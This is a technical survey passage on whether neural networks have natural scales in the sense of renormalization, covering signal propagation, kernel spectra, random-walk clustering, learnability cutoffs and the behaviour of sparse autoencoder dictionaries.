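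It also reproduced known results for the Ising model. For a block of 2 by 2 spins, the coarse variable depended equally on all four, as in Kadanoff's block scheme. Repeating the step up to four times on a grid of 128 by 128 spins located the critical temperature to within 1%. The estimated exponent for the growth of the correlation length near that temperature was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. For a long block of the one-dimensional chain, Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that keeping one end spin and dropping the rest, which is the standard step, preserves twice as much information as a majority vote of both ends. A majority vote of the whole block preserves almost none.

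Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that the general claim of 2014 was false, but they rejected the idea that renormalization and unsupervised learning are unrelated. What a network extracts depends on its training objective, which need not be to reproduce the data. Their own objective, however, needs a prior notion of distance to separate the region from its surroundings. A lattice supplies one, but an analyst studying a language model's activations would have to choose both the notion of distance and the width of the buffer.

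Other tests on standard machines also found a partial match at best. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained machines on 10 by 10 Ising grids at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They repeatedly passed samples from the visible units to the hidden ones and back, and used a separate network to estimate the temperature after each pass. Renormalization drives a grid away from the critical temperature of 2.27, making hot grids hotter and cold ones colder, but passes through the trained machines moved samples toward it. However, each pass returned to the full 100 spins, so this flow is closer to repeated reconstruction than to a stack of shrinking layers.

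*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019), by de Mello Koch and colleagues, compared a single trained layer with a single renormalization step. It compared correlations between hidden and visible units with those between block averages and the original spins, and found patterns resembling renormalization but also important differences. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) is more favourable. It offers a proof that training achieves the same goal as renormalization on the Ising chain, since both send the coupling to zero. But this equates renormalization with training time instead of depth, and the similarity is weak because a coupling of zero only means that the spins have become independent.

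### How far does a difference travel through an untrained network?

A different line of work finds a natural scale in depth itself. Schoenholz and colleagues, in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), studied networks with random weights, before any training. They followed two inputs through the layers and asked how similar their activations were at each depth. In a very wide network, the random choices average out, so the similarity c at one layer determines the similarity at the next by a fixed rule, c′ = f(c). Repeating the rule brings c to a limit c\*. Close to the limit, each layer multiplies the remaining gap by the slope of f at that point, which is called χ. After ℓ layers the gap is proportional to

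χ^ℓ = exp(−ℓ/ξ), with ξ = −1/ln χ

This is the formula for the correlation length of the Ising chain, with χ in place of tanh K. The characteristic depth ξ is 9.5 layers when χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers when χ = 0.99. After 50 layers, 0.5% of the gap remains in the first case and 61% in the second.

The typical size of the random weights and biases determines χ. With small weights, the network is in an ordered phase, in which any two inputs end up with the same activations. With large weights, it is in a chaotic phase, in which nearly identical inputs drift apart until their similarity settles at a lower value that doesn't depend on how similar they were at first. Both phases erase the original relationship between the inputs exponentially fast, so χ at the final similarity is below 1 in each. At the boundary between the phases, each layer leaves a small difference between two inputs' activations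 unchanged to first order, so χ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and ξ is infinite. The difference still shrinks, but as a power of depth, just as correlations follow a power law at a critical point.

Schoenholz and colleagues found that this depth limits how deep a trainable network can be, since training fails if no information about the input gets through. The scale is therefore real, but the designer sets it through the initial weights, whose spread Greenspan and colleagues count as a control parameter, like a network's width. An ordered network loses both the difference between a cat and a dog and the difference between two photographs of the same cat, whereas a useful coarse-graining would lose only the difference between the photographs.

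In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed this approach into a calculation for networks of finite width. They start from the joint probability distribution of a layer's activations over all random choices of the weights. Averaging over one layer gives the distribution for the next, and the numbers that describe the distribution change with depth much as K changes from step to step in the Ising chain. They call this process representation group flow, adapting the physicists' term "renormalization group", because the network's representation of its input changes from layer to layer.

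In an infinitely wide network, the distribution is Gaussian and different units in a layer are independent. Finite width introduces interactions between them. In a network tuned to the boundary between order and chaos, these interactions grow roughly in proportion to depth divided by width. For 50 layers of 1,000 units, this ratio is 0.05, small enough to treat the interactions as a correction. The new name seems wise because the randomness here is in the weights. Physicists average over the fine details of a material, while Roberts, Yaida and Hanin average over the possible initialisations of a network. Their flow doesn't separate fine details from coarse ones in an image or a text.

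### What carries over to trained transformers?

None of these results is directly about trained transformers. Training replaces the random weights with very atypical ones, so a formula for the average random network doesn't necessarily describe the trained network. The residual stream also changes the calculation, because it helps preserve information about the input.

The experiments on Boltzmann machines show that fitting data well doesn't by itself single out large-scale variables, and this probably applies more widely. A language model has a more specific objective, which requires it to keep whatever helps predict the text that follows. This resembles the objective of Koch-Janusz and Ringel with the buffer removed. Topic and tone help with prediction, but so does the immediately preceding word, and the objective gives no reason to discard information about that word in favour of topic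 and tone.

Earlier findings about transformers fit poorly with a sequence of renormalization steps. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, and Cheng and colleagues found that the number of independent variations peaks in the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues found that their models mostly kept working after they swapped two neighbouring layers. Such a swap would be impossible in a stack like Mehta and Schwab's, where each layer has a quarter as many units as the one below.

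The closest match to renormalization so far is in the convolutional networks of Cagnetta and colleagues, whose layers learned to ignore differences between synonyms. The class label determined what was relevant, and the data had definite levels to discard. Something similar could happen within a transformer for a particular behaviour, even if it doesn't happen for the network as a whole. A researcher could test this by perturbing a trained model's activations in many directions and measuring which changes grow and which fade on the way to a chosen output. This would give a separate factor for each direction, instead of the single χ of a random network.

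## Is there a natural cutoff in a network's spectrum?

A list of such factors, sorted by size, would be an example of a spectrum. Researchers looking for natural scales often use spectra because every matrix has one. A gap in the spectrum would also provide a cutoff that nobody had to choose, though the gap's meaning depends on the matrix.

| Matrix | What it records | Meaning of a large value |
|---|---|---|
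| Activation covariance | how a layer's activations vary together over many inputs | activations vary a lot along this direction |
| Weight matrix | how a layer transforms its input | the layer stretches inputs along this direction |
| Kernel | how similarly the network treats each pair of inputs | this pattern accounts for much of the similarity |

The values in the spectrum are eigenvalues for the covariance and the kernel, and singular values for the weight matrix. An eigenvector of a kernel assigns a number to each input, so it is a pattern across the dataset, such as "high before nouns and low elsewhere".

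None of these values directly measures importance. Activations can vary widely along a direction that has no effect on later layers, and a layer can strongly stretch a direction in which real inputs have no component. Only an experiment can show whether removing the small values harms the network.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose a layer has d = 1,000 activations that are independent noise, each with variance σ² = 1. The true covariance matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues, all equal to 1. An analyst has to estimate it from n inputs, however, and chance correlations spread the estimated eigenvalues over a range. When d and n are large, random-matrix theory puts the edges of this range at

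σ²(1 ± √(d/n))²

With n = 4,000 inputs, √(d/n) is 0.5 and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, even though no direction differs from any other. With 100,000 inputs, the edges are 0.81 and 1.21.

An eigenvalue well above the upper edge is unlikely to be noise, but one below it may still be real. A single direction with a larger true variance than the rest stands out only if that variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n), which is 1.5 here. A direction with a variance of 1.4 would not stand out until the analyst collected more inputs. The upper edge therefore limits which directions the analyst can detect from this sample, and the network may have others.

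A small sample can also create a gap. With 600 inputs, the estimated covariance of 1,000 activations has at most 599 nonzero eigenvalues, and the rest are exactly zero. This sharp cutoff comes from the sample size and would move to 699 if the analyst added another hundred inputs.

Real activations violate the formula's assumptions because units differ in variance and neighbouring tokens are correlated, so 4,000 tokens contain less information than 4,000 independent samples. A more realistic baseline would shuffle each unit's activations across inputs, which keeps its variance but destroys its relation to other units. The obvious baseline for weights is the random matrix from which training started, and for kernels it is the untrained network's kernel, which may already have gaps.

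### The tangent kernel

The gradient of a network's output f(x) lists how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. The empirical neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ) (∂f(x′)/∂W_μ)

The sum runs over all weights W_μ. If K(x, x′) is large, changing the weights to raise the output for x also raises it for x′, so training on one input affects the network's output for the other. The network's gradients provide a notion of distance between inputs, so the analyst doesn't have to supply one.

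Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the top eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel match known features. The simplest test used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by 29 (addition modulo 29). There are 841 possible pairs of a and b. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent a as the waves cos(2πka/29) and sin(2πka/29) for k from 1 to 14, represent b in the same way, and then combine these into waves in a + b and a − b. There are 28 waves for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

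The trained network's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. Each block of 56 is the right size for two families. Lin measured how much of a family lies within the span of a block's eigenvectors, on a scale where 28 means all of it. The top block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the next block scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random directions would score about 28 × 56/841 = 1.9. When Lin replaced 29 with 19, 23 or 31, the blocks changed size as expected, to 36, 44 and 60.

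This is about as clear as a spectral gap can be, but training produced only part of it. The top block already matched the waves in a and b before training. The network has a separate input unit for each value of a and each value of b, so two pairs have overlapping first-layer gradients only if they share a or b. The resulting kernel treats all values of a alike, and waves are eigenvectors of any matrix with that symmetry. The sharp drop at 56 therefore comes from the architecture and the data encoding. The next block does depend on training. Its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and grew fastest around when the network began to answer correctly on unseen pairs.

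Lin also trained a one-layer transformer on the same task. Such a transformer uses only a few frequencies, which differ between training runs, so they can't be predicted from the symmetry of the data. The main run used two frequencies. In several parts of the network, the top five eigenvectors contained the corresponding four waves almost completely, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. In four other runs, most overlaps were weaker, and the weakest occurred in runs that had not reached full accuracy. This test is also less informative about cutoffs, because the number five comes from the known number of frequencies (two waves for each, plus a constant), not from a reported gap. Lin had to analyse each part of the network separately, because their eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude and the largest would have dominated a combined spectrum.

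Lin also studied a real language model, Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple children's stories. Lin tested whether eigenvectors could identify 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. The score was the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, which is 0.5 by chance. The tangent kernel's best eigenvector scored higher than the best principal component of the activations for 13 of the 14 properties, including nouns (0.99 against 0.96) and plurals (0.80 against 0.72). The results mostly held on new samples of passages, though principal components did better on a few more properties than before.

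So the kernel's leading directions contain information the model has learned. But Lin used a fixed number of eigenvectors, the top 25 per layer, and the experiment doesn't identify a point where meaningful directions end. The evidence is also correlational, since Lin did not change the model along these directions to see whether its behaviour changed.

Training seems to concentrate the spectrum. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) tracked a six-layer network as it learned to classify points as inside or outside a circle. The twentieth eigenvalue of its tangent kernel fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2% within 2,000 steps, and the circular boundary appeared in the top eigenvectors. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) likewise found that a network trained on materials data had most of its spectral weight in a few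 leading directions. A steep spectrum makes a description that uses only a few directions more accurate, but it need not have a natural cutoff, since a smooth power law can be steep without a gap.

### Perturbing the weights

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs by changing the weights slightly, in ways that leave the network's overall performance nearly intact. They draw many sets of weights w from the distribution

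p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w\*‖²/2)

Here L is the loss (the network's total error on its training data) and w\* is the set of trained weights. The setting β keeps the loss low, and γ keeps the weights close to w\*. The loss kernel is the covariance, over these draws, of the errors on two inputs:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

If the same changes make the network worse on two inputs, the network probably processes those inputs in similar ways. When γ is very large, the draws scatter almost equally in all directions, and the loss kernel becomes proportional to a tangent kernel built from gradients of the loss.

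Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer to do both addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. If the two tasks used separate weights, the covariance between them should be zero. The measured covariances between tasks were clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This fits the prediction, although the researchers did not know enough about how the network worked internally to confirm that the weights were separate.

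They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a tree, so the results could be compared with an existing hierarchy. An image's nearest neighbours under the loss kernel came from nearby branches of the tree more often than chance. They had to exclude pairs with the same label, because noise in the final layer shifts the errors on all such images together. Even on an untrained network, ten steps of the sampling procedure were enough to recover every label.

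The similarities the kernel picks up depend on γ. At low values, neighbours tended to share colours, and as γ rose, they increasingly shared a branch of WordNet. The kernel stabilised at values of about 900 to 1,500. This stability across resolutions could be a sign of a natural scale, but some of it would occur regardless of what the network had learned, because a large γ pushes any network's loss kernel toward the same limit, the tangent kernel.

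Susceptibilities use the same random draws to relate tokens to parts of a network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied them to attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention layer. For a head C and a token y that follows the text x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where φ_C is the change in overall loss when only the weights of C vary, ℓ_xy is the error on that token and L is here the average error. It estimates how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples of y after x.

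Baker and colleagues measured this for a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, then computed the principal components of the resulting table of tokens and heads.

| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Main interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | dividing text into words |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | continuing repeated sequences |
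| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | matching brackets, less clearly |

The second component separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. The induction circuit's heads work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Baker and colleagues found this separation in all four training runs they examined. Some of them had identified the same heads in earlier work, using a different method.

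These spectra have a very large gap after the first component. Cutting there, or keeping only 95% of the variance, would discard the induction circuit, one of the best-understood mechanisms in this kind of network. The gap is a real property of the measurements, but it is the wrong cutoff for studying how the model handles repeated text.

### From similarities to groups

A spectrum can also show how many groups the inputs form. To see this, turn the kernel into a random walk. If its entries aren't negative, divide each row by its sum to get the probabilities with which a walker at one unit steps to each of the others. A walker will then spend a long time inside a group of similar units before leaving it. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of λ at each step, so it lasts for about

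τ = −1/ln λ

steps. This is the formula for the correlation length of the Ising chain, with steps in place of lattice spacings.

In a simple example, a walker moves among eight units grouped into four pairs, with two pairs in each half. At each step, it lands in its current pair with probability 0.90, in the other pair in the same half with probability 0.09, and in the other half with probability 0.01. Within each of these sets, it is equally likely to land on any unit, including its current one. The eigenvectors are then easy to find.

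| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Number | Lifetime in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight units equal | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| one half against the other | 0.90 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 1 | 49.5 |
| a pair against its sibling | 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 | 2 | 4.7 |
| one unit against its partner | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The number of eigenvalues above each gap matches the number of groups at one level, with two above the gap between 0.98 and 0.81 for the two halves, and four above the gap between 0.81 and 0 for the four pairs. The eigenvalues' lifetimes give the timescales of these levels. After 15 steps, information about the walker's starting pair within its half has shrunk to 4% of its initial strength, while information about its starting half remains at 74%. An analyst interested in that timescale could describe the system by its halves and ignore the pairs.

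Suppose a walker on a ring of 100 units stays put half the time and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours. The slowest patterns last 1,013, 253, 112, 63 and 40 steps, roughly in proportion to 1/k², so there is no obvious place for a cutoff. A clustering method set to find five groups will still return five arcs, but their boundaries could lie anywhere. Features that vary continuously, such as the hue of a colour, may have this kind of spectrum.

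A 2026 Fruit of Preterition blog post that credits Claude as a co-writer proposes using this method on trained networks, in response to the programme of Greenspan and colleagues. An analyst would turn the tangent kernel into a random walk, choose the number of groups from the gap in its spectrum, and then apply PCCA+, a technique for simplifying Markov chains. PCCA+ gives each unit a degree of membership in every group, so a weight that contributes to two circuits could belong partly to both. The method also produces a smaller random walk between the groups, and the analyst could apply the method again to that walk.

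One merit of the proposal is its built-in warning that if the spectrum has no gap, there is no reason to trust any grouping. However, the post reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that the tangent kernel has no dynamics of its own, so the random walk is a modelling choice. The kernel's entries can also be negative. The post suggests taking absolute values as one remedy, but this treats two inputs that pull the network's output in opposite directions as closely related.

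A gap can also appear without separate groups. In a simplified version of the kernel behind Lin's top block, a walker on the 841 pairs (a, b) keeps either a or b at each step and picks the other number at random. Apart from the constant pattern, this gives 56 eigenvalues of about 0.5, followed by a drop to nearly zero. The patterns above this gap last less than two steps, because every pair belongs to both a row and a column, so the walker is never trapped. An analyst should therefore check that the eigenvalues above a gap are close to 1 before counting groups.

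Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a different random-walk method on real data in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using the small language model Pythia-14M, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then ranked tokens by how easily a random walk from one starting token reaches them, and searched along this ranking for a set with low conductance, which is the share of the set's links that lead out of it. In the eight-unit example, the conductance is 0.10 for a pair and 0.01 for a half.

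Most of the 510 clusters seemed to follow a single theme. For example, asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters remained more tightly linked than random sets in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that they reflect patterns in the data that many models learn.

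The number 510 is not a natural scale. It depends on the conductance threshold and the number of neighbours, although Gordon and colleagues found the results robust to reasonable changes in these settings. The same search on larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because the measurements were noisier. So there is better evidence that particular groups exist than that there is a correct number of them.

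### Cutoffs set by data and training time

A spectrum without a gap can still have a cutoff if the network had too little data to learn its smaller modes. (A mode is an eigenvector together with its eigenvalue.) The clearest case is Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that very wide networks can approximate. Suppose the function to be learned is a sum of the kernel's eigenvectors with unknown coefficients, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance we expect a coefficient to have. With n examples and noise of variance σ², the data determine each coefficient with an error of variance about σ²/n. The best estimate then recovers, on average, a fraction

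λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of the true coefficient. A mode is learnable if λ is well above σ²/n and unlearnable if it is well below. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds a renormalization procedure on this distinction. It removes the unlearnable modes systematically, and the dataset determines the scale at which the procedure ends.

Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k⁻², the noise variance is 1 and there are 10,000 examples. The threshold σ²/n is 0.0001, so about 100 modes are learnable. The power law has no characteristic rank, so the noise and the amount of data determine this number. With four times as many examples, it would be 200. The cutoff is gradual. The network would recover 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000.

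This is an implicit cutoff in the sense of Greenspan and colleagues, with the advantage that it can be calculated from a formula. The formula would be harder to apply to a language model because it assumes a fixed kernel, whereas a real network's kernel changes during training, and because nobody knows what value of σ² would describe the unpredictability of text.

Training time can impose a similar cutoff. Lin reviews the standard result that, when a network's weights barely move, each training step multiplies the remaining error in a mode by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. After t steps, about exp(−ηλt) of the initial error remains, so the network has learned the modes with λ above roughly 1/(ηt). With the same k⁻² spectrum, η = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, this again gives about 100 modes. Lin stresses that the networks in the experiments were not in this regime.

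Large modes also come first in some networks whose weights move further. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed this for deep linear networks, which stack weight matrices without a nonlinear rule between them. In a two-layer version that starts from small weights, the network's strength a in a mode grows as

da/dt ∝ a(s − a)

where s is the strength of that mode in the relation between inputs and targets. Early growth is proportional to s, so a mode that is twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Growth is also slow while a is small, so each mode stays near zero for some time and then rises quickly. If the strengths are well separated, the network learns in distinct stages, and if they are closely spaced, the stages blur together.

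Later modes may still affect behaviour. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found that image networks learn useful, robust features first, and only later learn useful features that small changes to the image can easily disrupt. A description that stopped at the early modes could therefore miss what makes the network vulnerable to such changes.

Learning large modes first may also explain why networks learn coarse structure before fine in some experiments but not in others. In the ImageNet experiment, Adam and colleagues saw animals separate from objects early in training, then dogs form a cluster, then smaller groups appear. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers on tree-structured data and found that the models learned relations between nearby tokens first and the largest units last. If broad categories are the strongest signal in photographs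 and short-range correlations are the strongest in the tree-structured data, both networks learned the strongest signal first. Neither experiment tested this directly, but it would mean that networks learn modes in order of size, and go from coarse to fine only when the coarse distinctions have the largest modes.

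## Do feature dictionaries find a hierarchy or impose one?

The directions in a covariance spectrum are perpendicular, so a layer with 768 units has at most 768 of them. A network can represent many more features than that by giving them slightly overlapping directions, as long as only a few are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features by learning a dictionary that usually has more entries than the layer has units. The analyst chooses the number of entries, which has ranged from hundreds to millions. Small dictionaries tend to contain broad features and large ones narrow features, so dictionary size looks like a scale from coarse to fine. The levels on this scale could belong to the network or result from how the autoencoder learns.

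### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse one does this in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is a layer's activations for one token and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder computes f, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. An entry is active, or fires, when its number is above zero, and its encoder weights determine when that happens. The decoder adds each active entry's decoder direction, multiplied by the entry's number, to the reconstruction.

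Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the numbers in f, and λ sets its strength. Some versions instead keep only the k largest numbers for each token (TopK) or an average of k per token across a batch (BatchTopK).

A large dictionary could reconstruct the activations in many ways, most of them meaningless, so training penalizes using many entries at once. With this penalty, many entries respond to something a person can name. But the penalty favors using few entries whether or not they match the features the network uses, which matters most when some features are special cases of others.

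One consequence is feature splitting, in which several narrower entries replace a single entry as the dictionary grows. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless. For example, if one entry fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a small l, an analyst can easily recombine them.

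### Why general entries develop holes

A general entry can also remain in the larger dictionary but stop firing on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and showed how the sparsity penalty causes it.

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a unit vector p and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector c. Since "short" starts with S, the word produces p + c. An ideal dictionary has one entry for each vector, and both fire on "short". Suppose we then change both entries by an amount δ between 0 and 1.

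| Entry | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | p − δc | p |
| "short" | c | c + δp |

On "short", the general entry is now 1 − δ and the specific one is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is correct for every δ. But the total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest at δ = 1. The general entry is then zero on "short", and the specific entry supplies p as well as c.

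In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Absorption lowers the average combined activity of the two entries from 0.30 to 0.25. Many training procedures fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. The merged entry then has to reach 1.41 when both features are present, but the average still falls, to 0.27. The autoencoder learned the absorbed version, but it recovered all the features perfectly when they occurred independently.

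Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general entry still fired on inputs containing both, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength. So absorption is a sign that two features usually occur together, not necessarily that one is a kind of the other.

To find absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and fitted a linear probe for each letter. They looked for matching entries in Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. One entry, in a dictionary of about 16,000, seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were on S words with the share of S words it fired on, was 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short".

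On the word "short", the general "starts with S" entry did not fire, but an entry for "short" did. Its decoder direction aligned with the probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the general entry's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the entry, switching the entry off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the general feature on "short" and that the feature was in the wrong dictionary entry.

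Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed when all the general entries for the letter stay at zero and a single other entry, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of correctly probed words that are absorbed. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples and consider the rate an underestimate because it misses cases where several entries share the absorbed feature. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

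### Does any dictionary size fit the network?

If a certain number of entries matched the network, enlarging the dictionary beyond that number should improve it little. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

| Entries | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Fall in error from previous size |
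|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Each doubling of the dictionary's size brings a slightly smaller improvement than the last, and no size stands out. We would see this curve if the network had a long list of increasingly rare features, but also if larger dictionaries kept splitting the same features indefinitely.

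To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it rises, the added entry repeats something the smaller dictionary already represents, and should replace an existing entry. Testing every combination would take too long, so they treated an entry as carrying new information if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in the smaller dictionary.

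Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 879 had a close counterpart in the smallest and 657 did not. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. However, the cosine similarity threshold used to identify close counterparts is a rough guide, and the researchers had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma dictionaries.

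Some of the remaining entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary at once. Sparsity can explain this, but splitting doesn't. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two entries to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one entry. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its entries are not the network's basic features.

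Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder described each of the first dictionary's 49,152 directions using about 4 entries from a new dictionary of 2,304, and explained 55% of the variance of the directions. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 3,000.

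Large dictionaries therefore contain many combinations of coarser features. The 2,304 parts aren't necessarily the basic features, because the meta-autoencoder has its own size and sparsity constraint, and an analyst could presumably decompose its entries again. Leask and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose the dictionary size that suits their task, and they are unsure whether basic units exist. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries.

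### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary describes the network, it should not depend on the random weights its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once comparing encoders and once comparing decoders. An entry counted as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

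On a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 dictionary entries were shared between training runs. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 were. Even among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were clear. For example, one run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar entry in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

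The instability depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in autoencoders that penalize total activity than in TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of the first type, trained on GPT-2, had found more than 90% overlap. Overlap also grew with longer training.

The overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds shrank as the dictionaries grew. This could mean that the coarse entries belong to the network and the finest ones depend on the seed, as would happen if the analyst's explicit cutoff were finer than the network's implicit one. Alternatively, the larger dictionaries may have needed more training. An analyst could check by training dictionaries of each size until the overlap stops rising, then comparing the overlap across sizes.

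### When a feature is a curve

Some features vary continuously, and splitting them doesn't reveal narrower concepts. In GPT-2, a cluster of dictionary entries for the days of the week reconstructs activations arranged in a cycle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 entries, each entry covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until it had dozens. A circle has no natural number of arcs, but on a feature dashboard this splitting would look like a concept dividing into ever narrower ones.

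Such features could also crowd out others. Michaud and colleagues adapted Brill's model of how a network allocates its capacity. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n entries reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. The best way to share out N entries minimises Σ p_i n_i^−β, which gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features a dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size, N. If β is smaller, added entries keep going to the common features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, so many entries went to a single curved feature that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

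Nobody knows whether this happens in real language models, because the true values of α and β are unknown. The limited evidence suggests that it doesn't. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength of their toy features vary, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two entries per dimension. If many entries in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined covered the same curve, many should have had a nearly identical neighbour, but few did. Curved features are therefore a possible cause of splitting, but probably not the main one.

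### Dictionaries with levels built in

Splitting and absorption both come from training one flat dictionary to be as sparse as possible, so researchers have tried building levels into it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries, each containing all the entries of the smaller ones. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the largest dictionary has 65,536 entries, and the four smaller ones consist of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its own entries, and training minimises the sum of the five errors.

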